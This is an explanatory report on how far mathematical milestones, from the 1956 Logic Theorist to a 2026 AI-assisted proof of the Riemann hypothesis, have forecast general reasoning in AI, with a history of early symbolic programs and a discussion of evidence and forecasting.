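# How reliably success in mathematics has forecast general reasoning ability in AI

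## What does it mean for success in mathematics to forecast general reasoning?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tested machines on mathematics since the field began in the 1950s. Early programs proved theorems in logic. Much later ones solved school arithmetic, then competition problems, and in 2026 research problems that had been open for decades. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. At many of these points, some observers concluded that machines with broad reasoning ability were close, while others saw little more than skill at mathematics.

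Both readings appeared within days of the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who said people had named this problem in advance more often than any other warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) takes that view seriously but also raises the possibility that AI models could settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

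### General reasoning

General reasoning means the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, including problems without clear rules or a quick way to check the answer. Planning a wedding is an example, since the guests' wishes conflict and nobody can prove a seating plan correct. Narrow mathematical success means success in one mathematical task or field, regardless of what else the system can do.

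Researchers disagree about how to define general reasoning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites a 2007 survey that summarized about 70 definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. He himself defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what its designers built in and how much practice it has had. By this definition, no single skill proves intelligence, however difficult the skill is. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) suggests that his approach could be useful for AI too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses the term to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

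The choice of definition affects what success in mathematics can show. A follower of Boring could count a high mathematics score as a piece of general intelligence, while Chollet would first ask how much training it took. In *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, Kucharski discusses decisions that mathematics does not cover. He cites the Prussian legal code of 1794, whose drafters wrote more than 17,000 articles to try to cover every possible case, yet judges still faced cases it did not settle. This does not strictly contradict Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns only tasks whose answers someone can reliably test, because Kucharski's doubt is about everything else.

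### Why the inference works for people

People who can prove hard theorems are usually good at other subjects too. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance in different school subjects and found that every pair correlated positively. Mathematics correlated at 0.70 with classics and 0.64 with English, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many tests and populations. According to Krakauer, a single statistical dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

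Many people can still be much better at one thing than another. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes a long-running study of gifted American children who took the SAT, a college entrance test, at about age 12. Their combined mathematics and verbal score predicted how much they achieved as adults, for example in income and education, and the difference between the two scores predicted the field they achieved it in. Those who scored higher in mathematics than on the verbal section later earned more patents and more often worked in engineering, while those with the opposite pattern wrote more books and more often worked in journalism.

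Chollet explains why a person's skill at one task is evidence of more general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that also serve for learning other things. A machine can acquire the skill without those abilities. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through possible sequences of moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games. Developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by writing their own knowledge of a task into a program or by supplying enough training data, and the program need not gain any other ability as a result.

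Deep Blue and programs that can attempt only one kind of mathematics are specialised systems. They differ greatly from general-purpose models, which take on tasks of any kind, from drafting letters to attempting proofs. Chollet was writing before general-purpose models became common, but his point that training can produce skill without general ability still applies to them, because developers can train such a model very heavily on one subject.

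Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to an AI model with strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They ask for evidence of what statisticians call measurement invariance. Write *X* for the test score, *ξ* for the underlying ability, *g* for the group that the test-taker belongs to and *F* for the distribution of scores. The test is invariant if

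*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

which means that test-takers with the same ability *y* have the same spread of scores whichever group they come from. If this fails between humans and models, a score that signals broad ability in a student may signal something else in a model. Mathematics scores might still forecast breadth in models, but somebody has to establish that from data on models.

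### How language models learn and how people grade them

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. Large ones are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers train them on enormous collections of internet text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the training text records the products of human thinking, from political argument to mathematics, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those products.

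Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can mark many answers automatically, which makes mathematical skill unusually easy to improve through training. Alexander Wei of the AI company OpenAI told Scientific American that people agree about a proof more easily than about a poem, which makes mathematics a good proving ground.

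Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Kearns stresses that a benchmark score only estimates what users care about, which is whether a system can do mathematics. Contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, can make this estimate unreliable because a model may repeat an answer that it could not have worked out.

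Many mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, grade only the final answer. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes FrontierMath as a set of short-answer problems that need deep background knowledge and precise computation. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but a model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument or a good guess. Grading a proof requires checking the whole chain of reasoning, because one false step can invalidate it, and checking a long proof takes an expert a great deal of time.

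A formal proof lets a computer do this work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) starts with a theorem that 2 equals 2, written as a name, then the statement, then the proof. Anyone who has not finished the proof can type the word "sorry" in its place, and Lean will treat the goal as closed, so a file can look like a proof when it isn't one.

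At the centre of Lean is a small trusted program, the kernel, which has to accept every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running several other checkers too, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the rest. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the proof met:

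- the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis;
- the code compiles without errors;
- the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement;
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the further tests that AI-written code needs. A proof that passes those tests is correct. The checker works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a pass tells us nothing about the author's other abilities.

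### Three different claims

Plato thought that people with a natural talent for arithmetic tend to learn everything else quickly, and that practice in arithmetic makes even slow learners faster. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) quotes the passage as an early statement of a belief that still shapes school curricula. The passage combines an observation about natural ability with a claim about the effect of training.

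People who talk about AI often link mathematics to general reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* (artificial general intelligence) summarises an interview in which the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck compares training models on mathematics with teaching it to students, who learn it because it forces them to think logically. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow. The comparison with students implies that learning mathematics itself improves general reasoning. The remark about methods could be true even if mathematics contributed nothing, because the same method could improve each subject separately.

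It helps to give the claims separate names:

- **The milestone claim:** once a machine reaches a certain mathematical milestone, broad ability follows.
- **The ranking claim:** models that do better at mathematics also do better elsewhere.
- **The transfer claim:** training a model on mathematics improves it at other kinds of task.

Only the historical record can support the milestone claim. Testing it requires listing past milestones, including those that led to nothing further, and checking whether broad ability arrived within a set period, such as ten years. Without a deadline, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because broad ability arriving at any later time would count as success.

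The evidence for the ranking claim comes from tables of many models' scores on many tests, which statisticians have begun to analyse. Krakauer points out two problems. Developers train most models on overlapping internet text, which may by itself make scores on different tests correlate. Later models also score higher than early ones on nearly every test, so pooling models from several years inflates the correlations. Comparing models of similar age and size is fairer.

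Testing whether mathematical training transfers to other reasoning requires an experiment. Researchers can train one copy of a model on mathematics and another copy on an equal amount of something else, then test both outside mathematics. Work on people shows why the second copy needs training too. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies of music lessons for children. The lessons appeared to raise cognitive and school results by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing extra, but by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, when that group did some other activity.

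### How a common cause can mislead

Sala and Gobet also report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive ability. Yet they find little evidence that chess lessons make children cleverer, though only one of the chess studies used a comparison activity. They attribute the players' higher scores to able people being more likely to take up chess and do well at it. On this account, general ability raises both chess skill and other scores, and playing chess does not raise those other scores.

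Mathematics may be a little different. Attridge and Inglis followed 44 English sixth-form students taking mathematics and 38 taking literature for a year. On an 18-item test of reasoning with abstract patterns, the mathematics students started ahead, 9.64 to 6.94. Both groups improved slightly, and the lead did not grow significantly. But the mathematics students changed more in how they handled "if … then" statements. They moved towards treating "if there is a T on the card, there is a 7" as irrelevant to cards with no T, whereas logicians count the statement as true of those cards. This was a limited gain in one kind of reasoning, and because the students were not randomly assigned to subjects, something other than the lessons could have produced it.

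Among language models, size is an obvious common cause, and Kearns argues that it dominates many statistical estimates of ability. Some invented scores show what this can do:

| Model | Mathematics | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 25 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 |
| Medium, after extra mathematics training | 70 | 50 |
| Large | 80 | 75 |

The small, medium and large models rank in order of size on both tests, so the ranking claim is true. The extra training raises the medium model's mathematics score by 20 points but doesn't change its law score, so the transfer claim is false. If the developers continued this training until the medium model scored 90 in mathematics, it would overtake the large model there but still trail it in law, and the ranking claim would begin to fail too.

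### How much a milestone should change a forecast

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the updated forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will have general reasoning within five years. She thinks an AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a certain mathematics prize this year if that hypothesis is true, and a 20 percent chance if it is false. If an AI wins, she multiplies her odds by 60/20, or 3, which gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. If none wins, she multiplies them by 40/80, or 0.5, which gives 1 to 8, a probability of about 11 percent.

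Now suppose she learns that a specialised system could win the prize. A determined team might build one whether or not general reasoning is near, so she raises her estimate of the chance of a win if it is not near from 20 percent to 50. The ratio falls to 1.2, and a win raises her forecast only from 20 percent to about 23. Difficulty alone does not raise the ratio. A feat with a 1 percent chance under either hypothesis has a ratio of 1, so it should not change her forecast, however much it surprises her.

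Odds on an event therefore don't determine what it would imply. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet in 2022 on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but working out what a medal would imply also requires the probability of a win under each hypothesis. Those probabilities depend on how the system wins. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* makes the related point that the particular problems and how the systems solve them matter more than the colour of the medal. A win by a general-purpose model with no special preparation would raise the forecaster's ratio of the two probabilities, and months of prior training on olympiad problems would reverse part of that increase.

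## What did the first theorem-proving programs lead people to expect?

In 1955 and 1956, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. Some people regard it as the first AI program. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) quotes Edward Feigenbaum, then a student of Simon's, who remembered the class looking blank when Simon told them in January 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas.

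No computer had run the program yet. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students worked through its instructions by hand, each playing the part of one component. RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC, produced the first machine proof in August 1956.

### How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

The theorems came from chapter two of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. They concern statements built from "not", "or" and "implies". Below, ~*p* means "not *p*", *p* ∨ *q* means "*p* or *q* or both", and *p* ⊃ *q* means "*p* implies *q*". The program could use five axioms and the theorems from earlier in the chapter.

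It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, using three methods:

- substitution, which replaces the letters in an axiom or earlier theorem with other expressions, to see whether the result is the goal;
- detachment, which looks for a known theorem of the form *p* ⊃ *q*, where *q* is the goal, and makes *p* the new goal;
- chaining, which proves *p* ⊃ *r* by finding a known theorem *p* ⊃ *q* and making *q* ⊃ *r* the new goal, or the other way round.

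Theorem 2.45, for example, states that ~(*p* ∨ *q*) ⊃ ~*p*, or in words, if "*p* or *q*" is false then *p* is false. The program cannot derive it from an earlier theorem by substitution alone. To use detachment, it needs a theorem whose right-hand side has the same shape as the goal, such as theorem 2.16, (*p* ⊃ *q*) ⊃ (~*q* ⊃ ~*p*). Replacing *q* with *p* ∨ *q* makes the right-hand side identical to the goal. The program must then prove the left-hand side, which has become *p* ⊃ (*p* ∨ *q*). The search ends there because this is theorem 2.2.

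On the JOHNNIAC, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. It later found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia*, and Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. Most of the 14 failures ran out of time or memory, but the program could not have proved theorem 2.13 with its methods, however long it ran.

The test was somewhat easier than the score suggests, because the program could use every earlier theorem, including those it had failed to prove. Moews and Shrager ran the code that Newell and Simon had published in 1956, probably for the first time on any machine. After they repaired misprints and bugs, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. It failed to prove Theorem 2.16, which the proof above relies on. The code could detect that a proof existed but had no instructions for writing one out. Still, the rerun gives good reason to believe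 the original score.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) were more interested in how the program reached its score than in the score itself. They presented the program as a theory of how people solve problems, which psychologists could test by comparing the problems that were hard for people with those that were hard for the program. They also wrote that such a theory describes one organism in one class of situations, and that the program must be modified when the situation changes. This claim about breadth was modest, but Simon had already made a much bolder one in public.

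### The ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management. He had prepared the speech with Newell, and it appeared in the society's journal as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long passages. Simon made four predictions, all for "within ten years":

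| Prediction | Situation in late 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | The program Mac Hack was playing in amateur tournaments | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | No program had done so | Programs settled some open questions by the 1990s, and AI helped prove famous conjectures in 2026 |
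| A computer will write music that critics credit with "considerable aesthetic value" | Computers had composed music, but without general acceptance from critics | David Cope's programs imitated classical composers convincingly in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about such programs | Some theories did | Computer models became common, but most theories still take other forms |

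The closest thing to a new theorem in the 1960s came from a program called SAM, which found a lemma that settled an open question about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure. But a mathematician was guiding the program, and few mathematicians would have called the lemma important.

These four predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. Simon also claimed, much more broadly and without giving a date, that machines now existed that "think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He included ill-structured problems in this range, meaning those where nobody can state the goal in numbers or give a reliable procedure for reaching it. He said most important decisions in organisations are of this kind, and gave the example of an executive searching for words while drafting a sick-leave policy. Solving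 such problems is close to what general reasoning means in this report.

Simon's evidence for such a large claim was a small group of programs, and he warned his audience that successful ones were "still very few". The Logic Theorist had been described most fully. He also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played draughts fairly well and one that composed music. He was therefore arguing partly from the variety of these programs, and mathematics was only one case among several. But each program did only one thing, so their variety did not show that a single machine could do many.

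The mathematician Richard Bellman, who invented the optimisation method called dynamic programming, attacked the predictions in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958). He wrote sarcastically that anyone who wants honour as a prophet should follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell replied in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958), where they summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that psychologists also objected to the speech.

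Simon never withdrew his predictions. When the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him in 1998 to ask for the source of the one about chess, Simon replied that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He has a case, at least for chess, if the test is whether computers would ever do these things. But he was wrong by his own deadline, and the machine that eventually won at chess could not do unrelated work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

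Conversable Economist suggests that experts can be so excited by progress in their field that they underestimate its difficulties. It adds, fairly, that excessive optimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism wrong.

### Wang's faster program

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs at an IBM laboratory. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports that the first proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes, most of it spent reading and printing. The Logic Theorist, running on the JOHNNIAC computer, had taken 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and had reported failure on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes. Wang's program proved them in about 3 and 6 seconds, respectively.

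Wang made no attempt to imitate human thought. His program used a procedure from mathematical logic that removes the symbols "not", "or" and so on, one at a time, until only letters remain. Each line has an arrow in it. If everything to the left of the arrow is true, then at least one thing to the right must be true. For theorem 2.45 the program starts with the first line below and works down:

1. ~(*P* ∨ *Q*) → ~*P*
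2. → ~*P*, *P* ∨ *Q*
3. *P* → *P* ∨ *Q*
4. *P* → *P*, *Q*

The second line comes from moving *P* ∨ *Q* across the arrow and dropping its "not", and the third from doing the same to *P*. The fourth replaces *P* ∨ *Q* with a list of the two letters. *P* is then on both sides, so the line must hold, and because each line is equivalent to the one before, the theorem holds too. If the two sides of a final line shared no letter, the program would have a counterexample. Every step removes a symbol, so the procedure always finishes, and it doesn't depend on guessing which earlier theorem might help.

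Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered automatic procedures and rejected them. One such procedure, the truth table, checks every combination of true and false for a theorem's letters. Theorem 2.45 has two letters, so there are only four combinations. The three objected that a truth table does not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense, and that automatic methods that do would need thousands of years for this theorem. Wang answered that they had picked a particularly inefficient method for comparison. His own took less than a quarter of a second of computing time and printed a proof.

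Wang's program may have been faster partly because it ran on an IBM 704, but his result still badly weakens the Logic Theorist's score as evidence of general reasoning. A forecaster in 1956 might have thought that a machine was unlikely to prove these theorems without something like human intelligence. Wang showed that a short, rigid procedure can prove all of them, which brings the likelihood ratio close to 1.

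Newell, Shaw and Simon could reply that they had never relied on the number of theorems their program proved. Wang himself expected people to call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different. If the Logic Theorist found proofs the way people do, its method might work on other problems, whereas Wang's plainly would not. The question then becomes whether a machine's method works on anything else, rather than whether the machine can prove theorems.

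Wang's second program is relevant to the prediction of an important theorem because it could easily check whether a formula was a theorem but had difficulty picking out the interesting ones. It generated logical formulas and was meant to keep only the interesting theorems. In an hour it tested about 14,000 formulas and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang was disappointed, because his rules for spotting trivial results were too crude and let far too many through.

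Wang was optimistic too, although mainly about mathematics. He thought machines could prove difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". In July 1960, The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that an IBM computer called Stretch had proved 376 *Principia* theorems for him in nine minutes, after he spent seven hours coding them. He told his audience that results so far had been slight, but better than he expected.

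### What was general about the General Problem Solver?

Newell, Shaw and Simon began work in 1957 on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, an attempt to separate a method of solving problems from knowledge about any particular subject. The method was means-ends analysis, which they developed partly by studying how people prove theorems. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

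Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and a car reduces distance. But his car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so his next goal is to contact the shop, which he can do by telephone.

The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes the aim as solving problems in a new area, given knowledge about that area. For each kind of problem, somebody had to supply

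- the starting situation and the goal;
- the actions available and their effects;
- a way of detecting differences;
- a table showing which actions reduce which differences.

In the nursery school example, this means a person would already have given the program the facts that cars reduce distance, dead batteries stop cars and shops sell batteries. GPS was general in that the same search procedure could work on any problem set out in this form. A person still had to decide what the problem was and which facts mattered, and those decisions are a large part of solving Simon's ill-structured problems.

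By 1963 the General Problem Solver (GPS) had versions for logic and for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat for two and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. George Ernst and Allen Newell's *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969) covers eleven kinds of task, including simple integrals, theorems in logic, the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with two jugs, parsing sentences and completing letter series.

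The results from the General Problem Solver (GPS) are better evidence of breadth than the Logic Theorist's score, because a single method handled logic, puzzles and a little grammar. But the tasks were all small, with exact rules and a definite goal, and a researcher had to encode each one. Nobody got GPS to solve substantial problems from everyday life.

### Geometry and calculus

Other researchers meanwhile moved on to school and university mathematics. Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM built a plane geometry program that proved its first theorem in 1959. It later solved dozens of problems from high-school textbooks and exams, some of them quite hard for an average student.

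Like the Logic Theorist, the geometry program worked backwards from the goal. Its main advance was to also use a diagram, which the researchers supplied as coordinates. To prove two angles equal, it might look for a pair of congruent triangles containing them. There are usually many pairs to try, but most are obviously unequal in the diagram, so the program discarded those before attempting a proof. The diagram only guided the search, and the proof still had to follow from the axioms.

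In 1961, James Slagle wrote SAINT, a program that solved integrals, for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It first checked whether an integral matched a standard form. If not, it tried transformations such as splitting a sum into parts or changing the variable, and estimated which of the resulting integrals would be easiest. Slagle tested it on 54 questions from MIT's final exams in first-year calculus, and it solved 52 in an average of two minutes each. In *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* (1963), he put its performance at about the level of "a good college freshman".

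Comparing SAINT with students was fair for integration. But a student who can answer those questions can also read them and write an essay. SAINT could do neither, and somebody had to type in each integral in a special notation. The score was therefore evidence of broader abilities in a student but not in the program, which is the problem Sühr and colleagues describe with their heart rate monitor example.

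### Combinatorial explosion

The search programs all faced the same difficulty. If there are *b* options at each step and a solution takes *d* steps, a complete search has to consider *b*^*d* sequences. This number grows so quickly with *d* that people call it a combinatorial explosion. The table shows how long a complete search would take on a computer that checks 1,000 sequences a second:

| Options at each step | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
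|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 32 years | 32 trillion years |
| 3 | under a second | 9 minutes | 9 years |

Faster hardware helps little. With ten options at each step, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Reducing the number of options is much more effective. Newell and Simon knew this from the start, so they gave the Logic Theorist rules of thumb, or heuristics, for choosing what to try. In the table, going from ten options to three cuts the search time from 32 years to 9 minutes. But even with three options, doubling the length of the solution raises the time to 9 years.

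The best heuristics also tended to depend on the subject. Gelernter's diagram was excellent for discarding false statements about triangles but useless for integrals. So a program could become more powerful by gaining knowledge of one field without becoming more general. Feigenbaum, who as a student had heard Simon announce a thinking machine, worked with Buchanan and Lederberg on DENDRAL, a program that solved problems in organic chemistry. Their paper *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1970) discussed the performance problems that come with too much generality.

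Wang's procedure avoided guesswork for the theorems in chapter two, but no procedure can always tell in a finite time whether a statement containing "for all" and "there exists" is a theorem. Wang pointed out that a search for a proof of such a statement might continue forever without anyone knowing that it would.

### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the replies

The MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He described how striking early results in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition gave way to unexpected difficulties. Researchers treated the early results as the first steps towards general intelligence. Dreyfus replied that by the same reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel,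 who made a similar criticism.

The argument holds even if machines could one day think, because a first step counts as progress towards a goal only if the remaining steps are of a similar kind, and success at the first step cannot establish that. Dreyfus also doubted that the remaining steps were similar. He thought that people notice what matters in a situation without checking each possibility, and that they can cope with ambiguity without first removing it. He argued that the people who wrote the early programs had done this part themselves when they chose how to represent the problem. The tables that GPS needed are an example.

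Dreyfus also drew stronger conclusions about what digital computers could never do, and these were easier to attack. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT accused him of a series of fallacies. Mac Hack had beaten Dreyfus at chess the year before. The loss was embarrassing for Dreyfus, who had been scornful about chess programs, and AI researchers greatly enjoyed it. But it did not refute the point about first steps, because Mac Hack could only play chess.

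The applied mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, a review that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned and published in 1973. He thought that no part of the field had produced discoveries with the major impact researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, which he thought made general-purpose methods break down as the amount of knowledge grew. In his view, programs did well roughly to the extent that programmers had built in knowledge of a particular problem. Theorem proving was one of his examples. British funding for AI shrank after the report.

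Dreyfus and Lighthill therefore disagreed about why early success had misled people. Dreyfus thought that human intelligence was mostly not a search through explicit facts. Lighthill objected that such a search became impossibly large. His objection is easier to test, and the record up to 1973 supported it, but it was more vulnerable to a new method that could narrow a search without hand-written rules for each subject.

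John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, reviewed Lighthill's report in 1974. He complained that Lighthill had judged AI by its usefulness for automation and for studying the brain, and had overlooked its main purpose. McCarthy saw AI as a science in its own right, the study of how any system can solve problems and achieve goals in complicated situations. On this view, slow progress was no more a reason to condemn AI than it would be to condemn physics.

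But McCarthy admitted that the field had faults. He wrote that much AI work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody got a computer to do something no computer had done before and published a paper reporting it, with little or no account of the mechanism that made it work. Readers could not tell from such a paper whether the method would be useful elsewhere.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), based on their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores, combines and changes symbols, as a digital computer does. They claimed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", by which they meant action with the same scope as human intelligence. This helps to explain why theorem proving impressed them so much. If intelligence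 consists of manipulating symbols, a program that proves theorems already has the right ingredients and only needs more of them, better organised.

They regarded this as an empirical hypothesis and cited two decades of programs and psychological experiments as evidence. Even if it is true, it does not predict when general intelligence will be achieved. It implies that some large enough symbol system could be generally intelligent, but not that a program that proves 38 theorems is close to being so. No program had general reasoning ability ten years after the Logic Theorist's first proof, or by 1973.

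According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell focused increasingly in his later career on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept the Logic Theorist, GPS and a chess program from developing into a general theory of the mind. His last book on the subject, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, came out in 1990.

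## Why did later symbolic programs stay good only at mathematics?

In the 1970s many AI researchers stopped looking for one method that would solve every kind of problem and instead wrote programs with a great deal of built-in knowledge about a single subject. These programs were still symbolic, meaning that they applied explicit rules to symbols, unlike neural networks. Some of them did far better at mathematics than the programs of the 1950s. Macsyma solved integrals that most people could not, AM produced mathematical ideas that nobody had given it, and in 1996 EQP proved a conjecture that had been open for about 60 years, but none of the three became good at reasoning in general.

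### Computer algebra

SAINT, the calculus program from 1961, found integrals largely by trial and error. HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, reproduces Slagle's description of its most successful rule, which was to look for a part of the expression whose derivative divides the rest. In the integral of *x* sin(*x*²), for example, the derivative of *x*² is 2*x*, and *x* is a factor of the expression. Substituting *u* for *x*² turns the problem into half the integral of sin *u*, which gives −½ cos(*x*²) plus a constant. SAINT often had to try several such substitutions before one worked.

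Joel Moses, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SIN, a successor to SAINT. In *Symbolic Integration*, Moses (1967) reported that SIN solved most of SAINT's problems in under a second and could handle integrals nearly as difficult as those in the larger published tables. According to lecture slides from MIT, SAINT searched and backtracked, as people seemed to, while SIN almost always chose the right method first. The mathematician Robert Risch then found a procedure that is guaranteed to integrate an expression if an answer in ordinary functions exists. So as programs got better at integration, they relied less on search, which was the part of SAINT most likely to be useful for other problems.

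Moses and his colleagues combined several such programs into Macsyma, which they developed at MIT from the late 1960s. It could simplify formulas, solve equations and integrate. By the mid-1970s, scientists and engineers across the United States were using it over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and NASA and the US Navy helped pay for it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec called MIT's algebra system "better in many ways than most humans experienced in those fields".

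Macsyma's developers made large claims for it, but only about mathematics. They predicted that applied mathematicians would need books only for "tutorial exposition", and they hoped it would free people for planning, interpretation and conjecture. But users had to do a lot of planning to run the program, because they had to break a problem into pieces Macsyma could handle and put each piece in a form it accepted, with the help of a manual about 300 pages long. The developers admitted that the answers were often too long and unwieldy to give much insight.

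Algebra is useful in many sciences, so Macsyma had users in many fields, but a person first had to turn each problem into formulas. People came to see it as a tool and stopped treating integration as a sign of intelligence. This was reasonable, because Moses and Risch had shown that fixed methods could do much of integration, as Wang had shown for logic. AI researchers sometimes complain, with some truth, that a task stops counting as intelligent as soon as a machine can do it.

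### AM and Eurisko

Inventing mathematics seems much harder to reduce to fixed methods. Douglas Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford University, *AM* (1976), described a program that looked for interesting concepts rather than a proof of a given theorem. Lenat gave AM 115 starting concepts, mostly from set theory. Each had slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them empty. About 250 rules of thumb proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and gave reasons for them. AM kept the tasks in order of priority and repeatedly carried out the top one.

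AM represented many of its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and it made new concepts by changing them. One of its early steps led towards numbers:

1. AM started with a test of whether two lists are equal. The test compares their first items, then does the same with what is left of each list, until both run out.
2. It tried the test on examples and found very few equal pairs. One of its rules said to generalise a test that rarely succeeds.
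3. It removed the comparison of items. The new test checks only whether the two lists run out together, so it succeeds whenever they have the same length.

Having the same length is the basis of counting, and from there AM went on to arithmetic, divisors and prime numbers. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reported that in an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts. It also arrived at the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but only as a conjecture, because AM could not prove anything.

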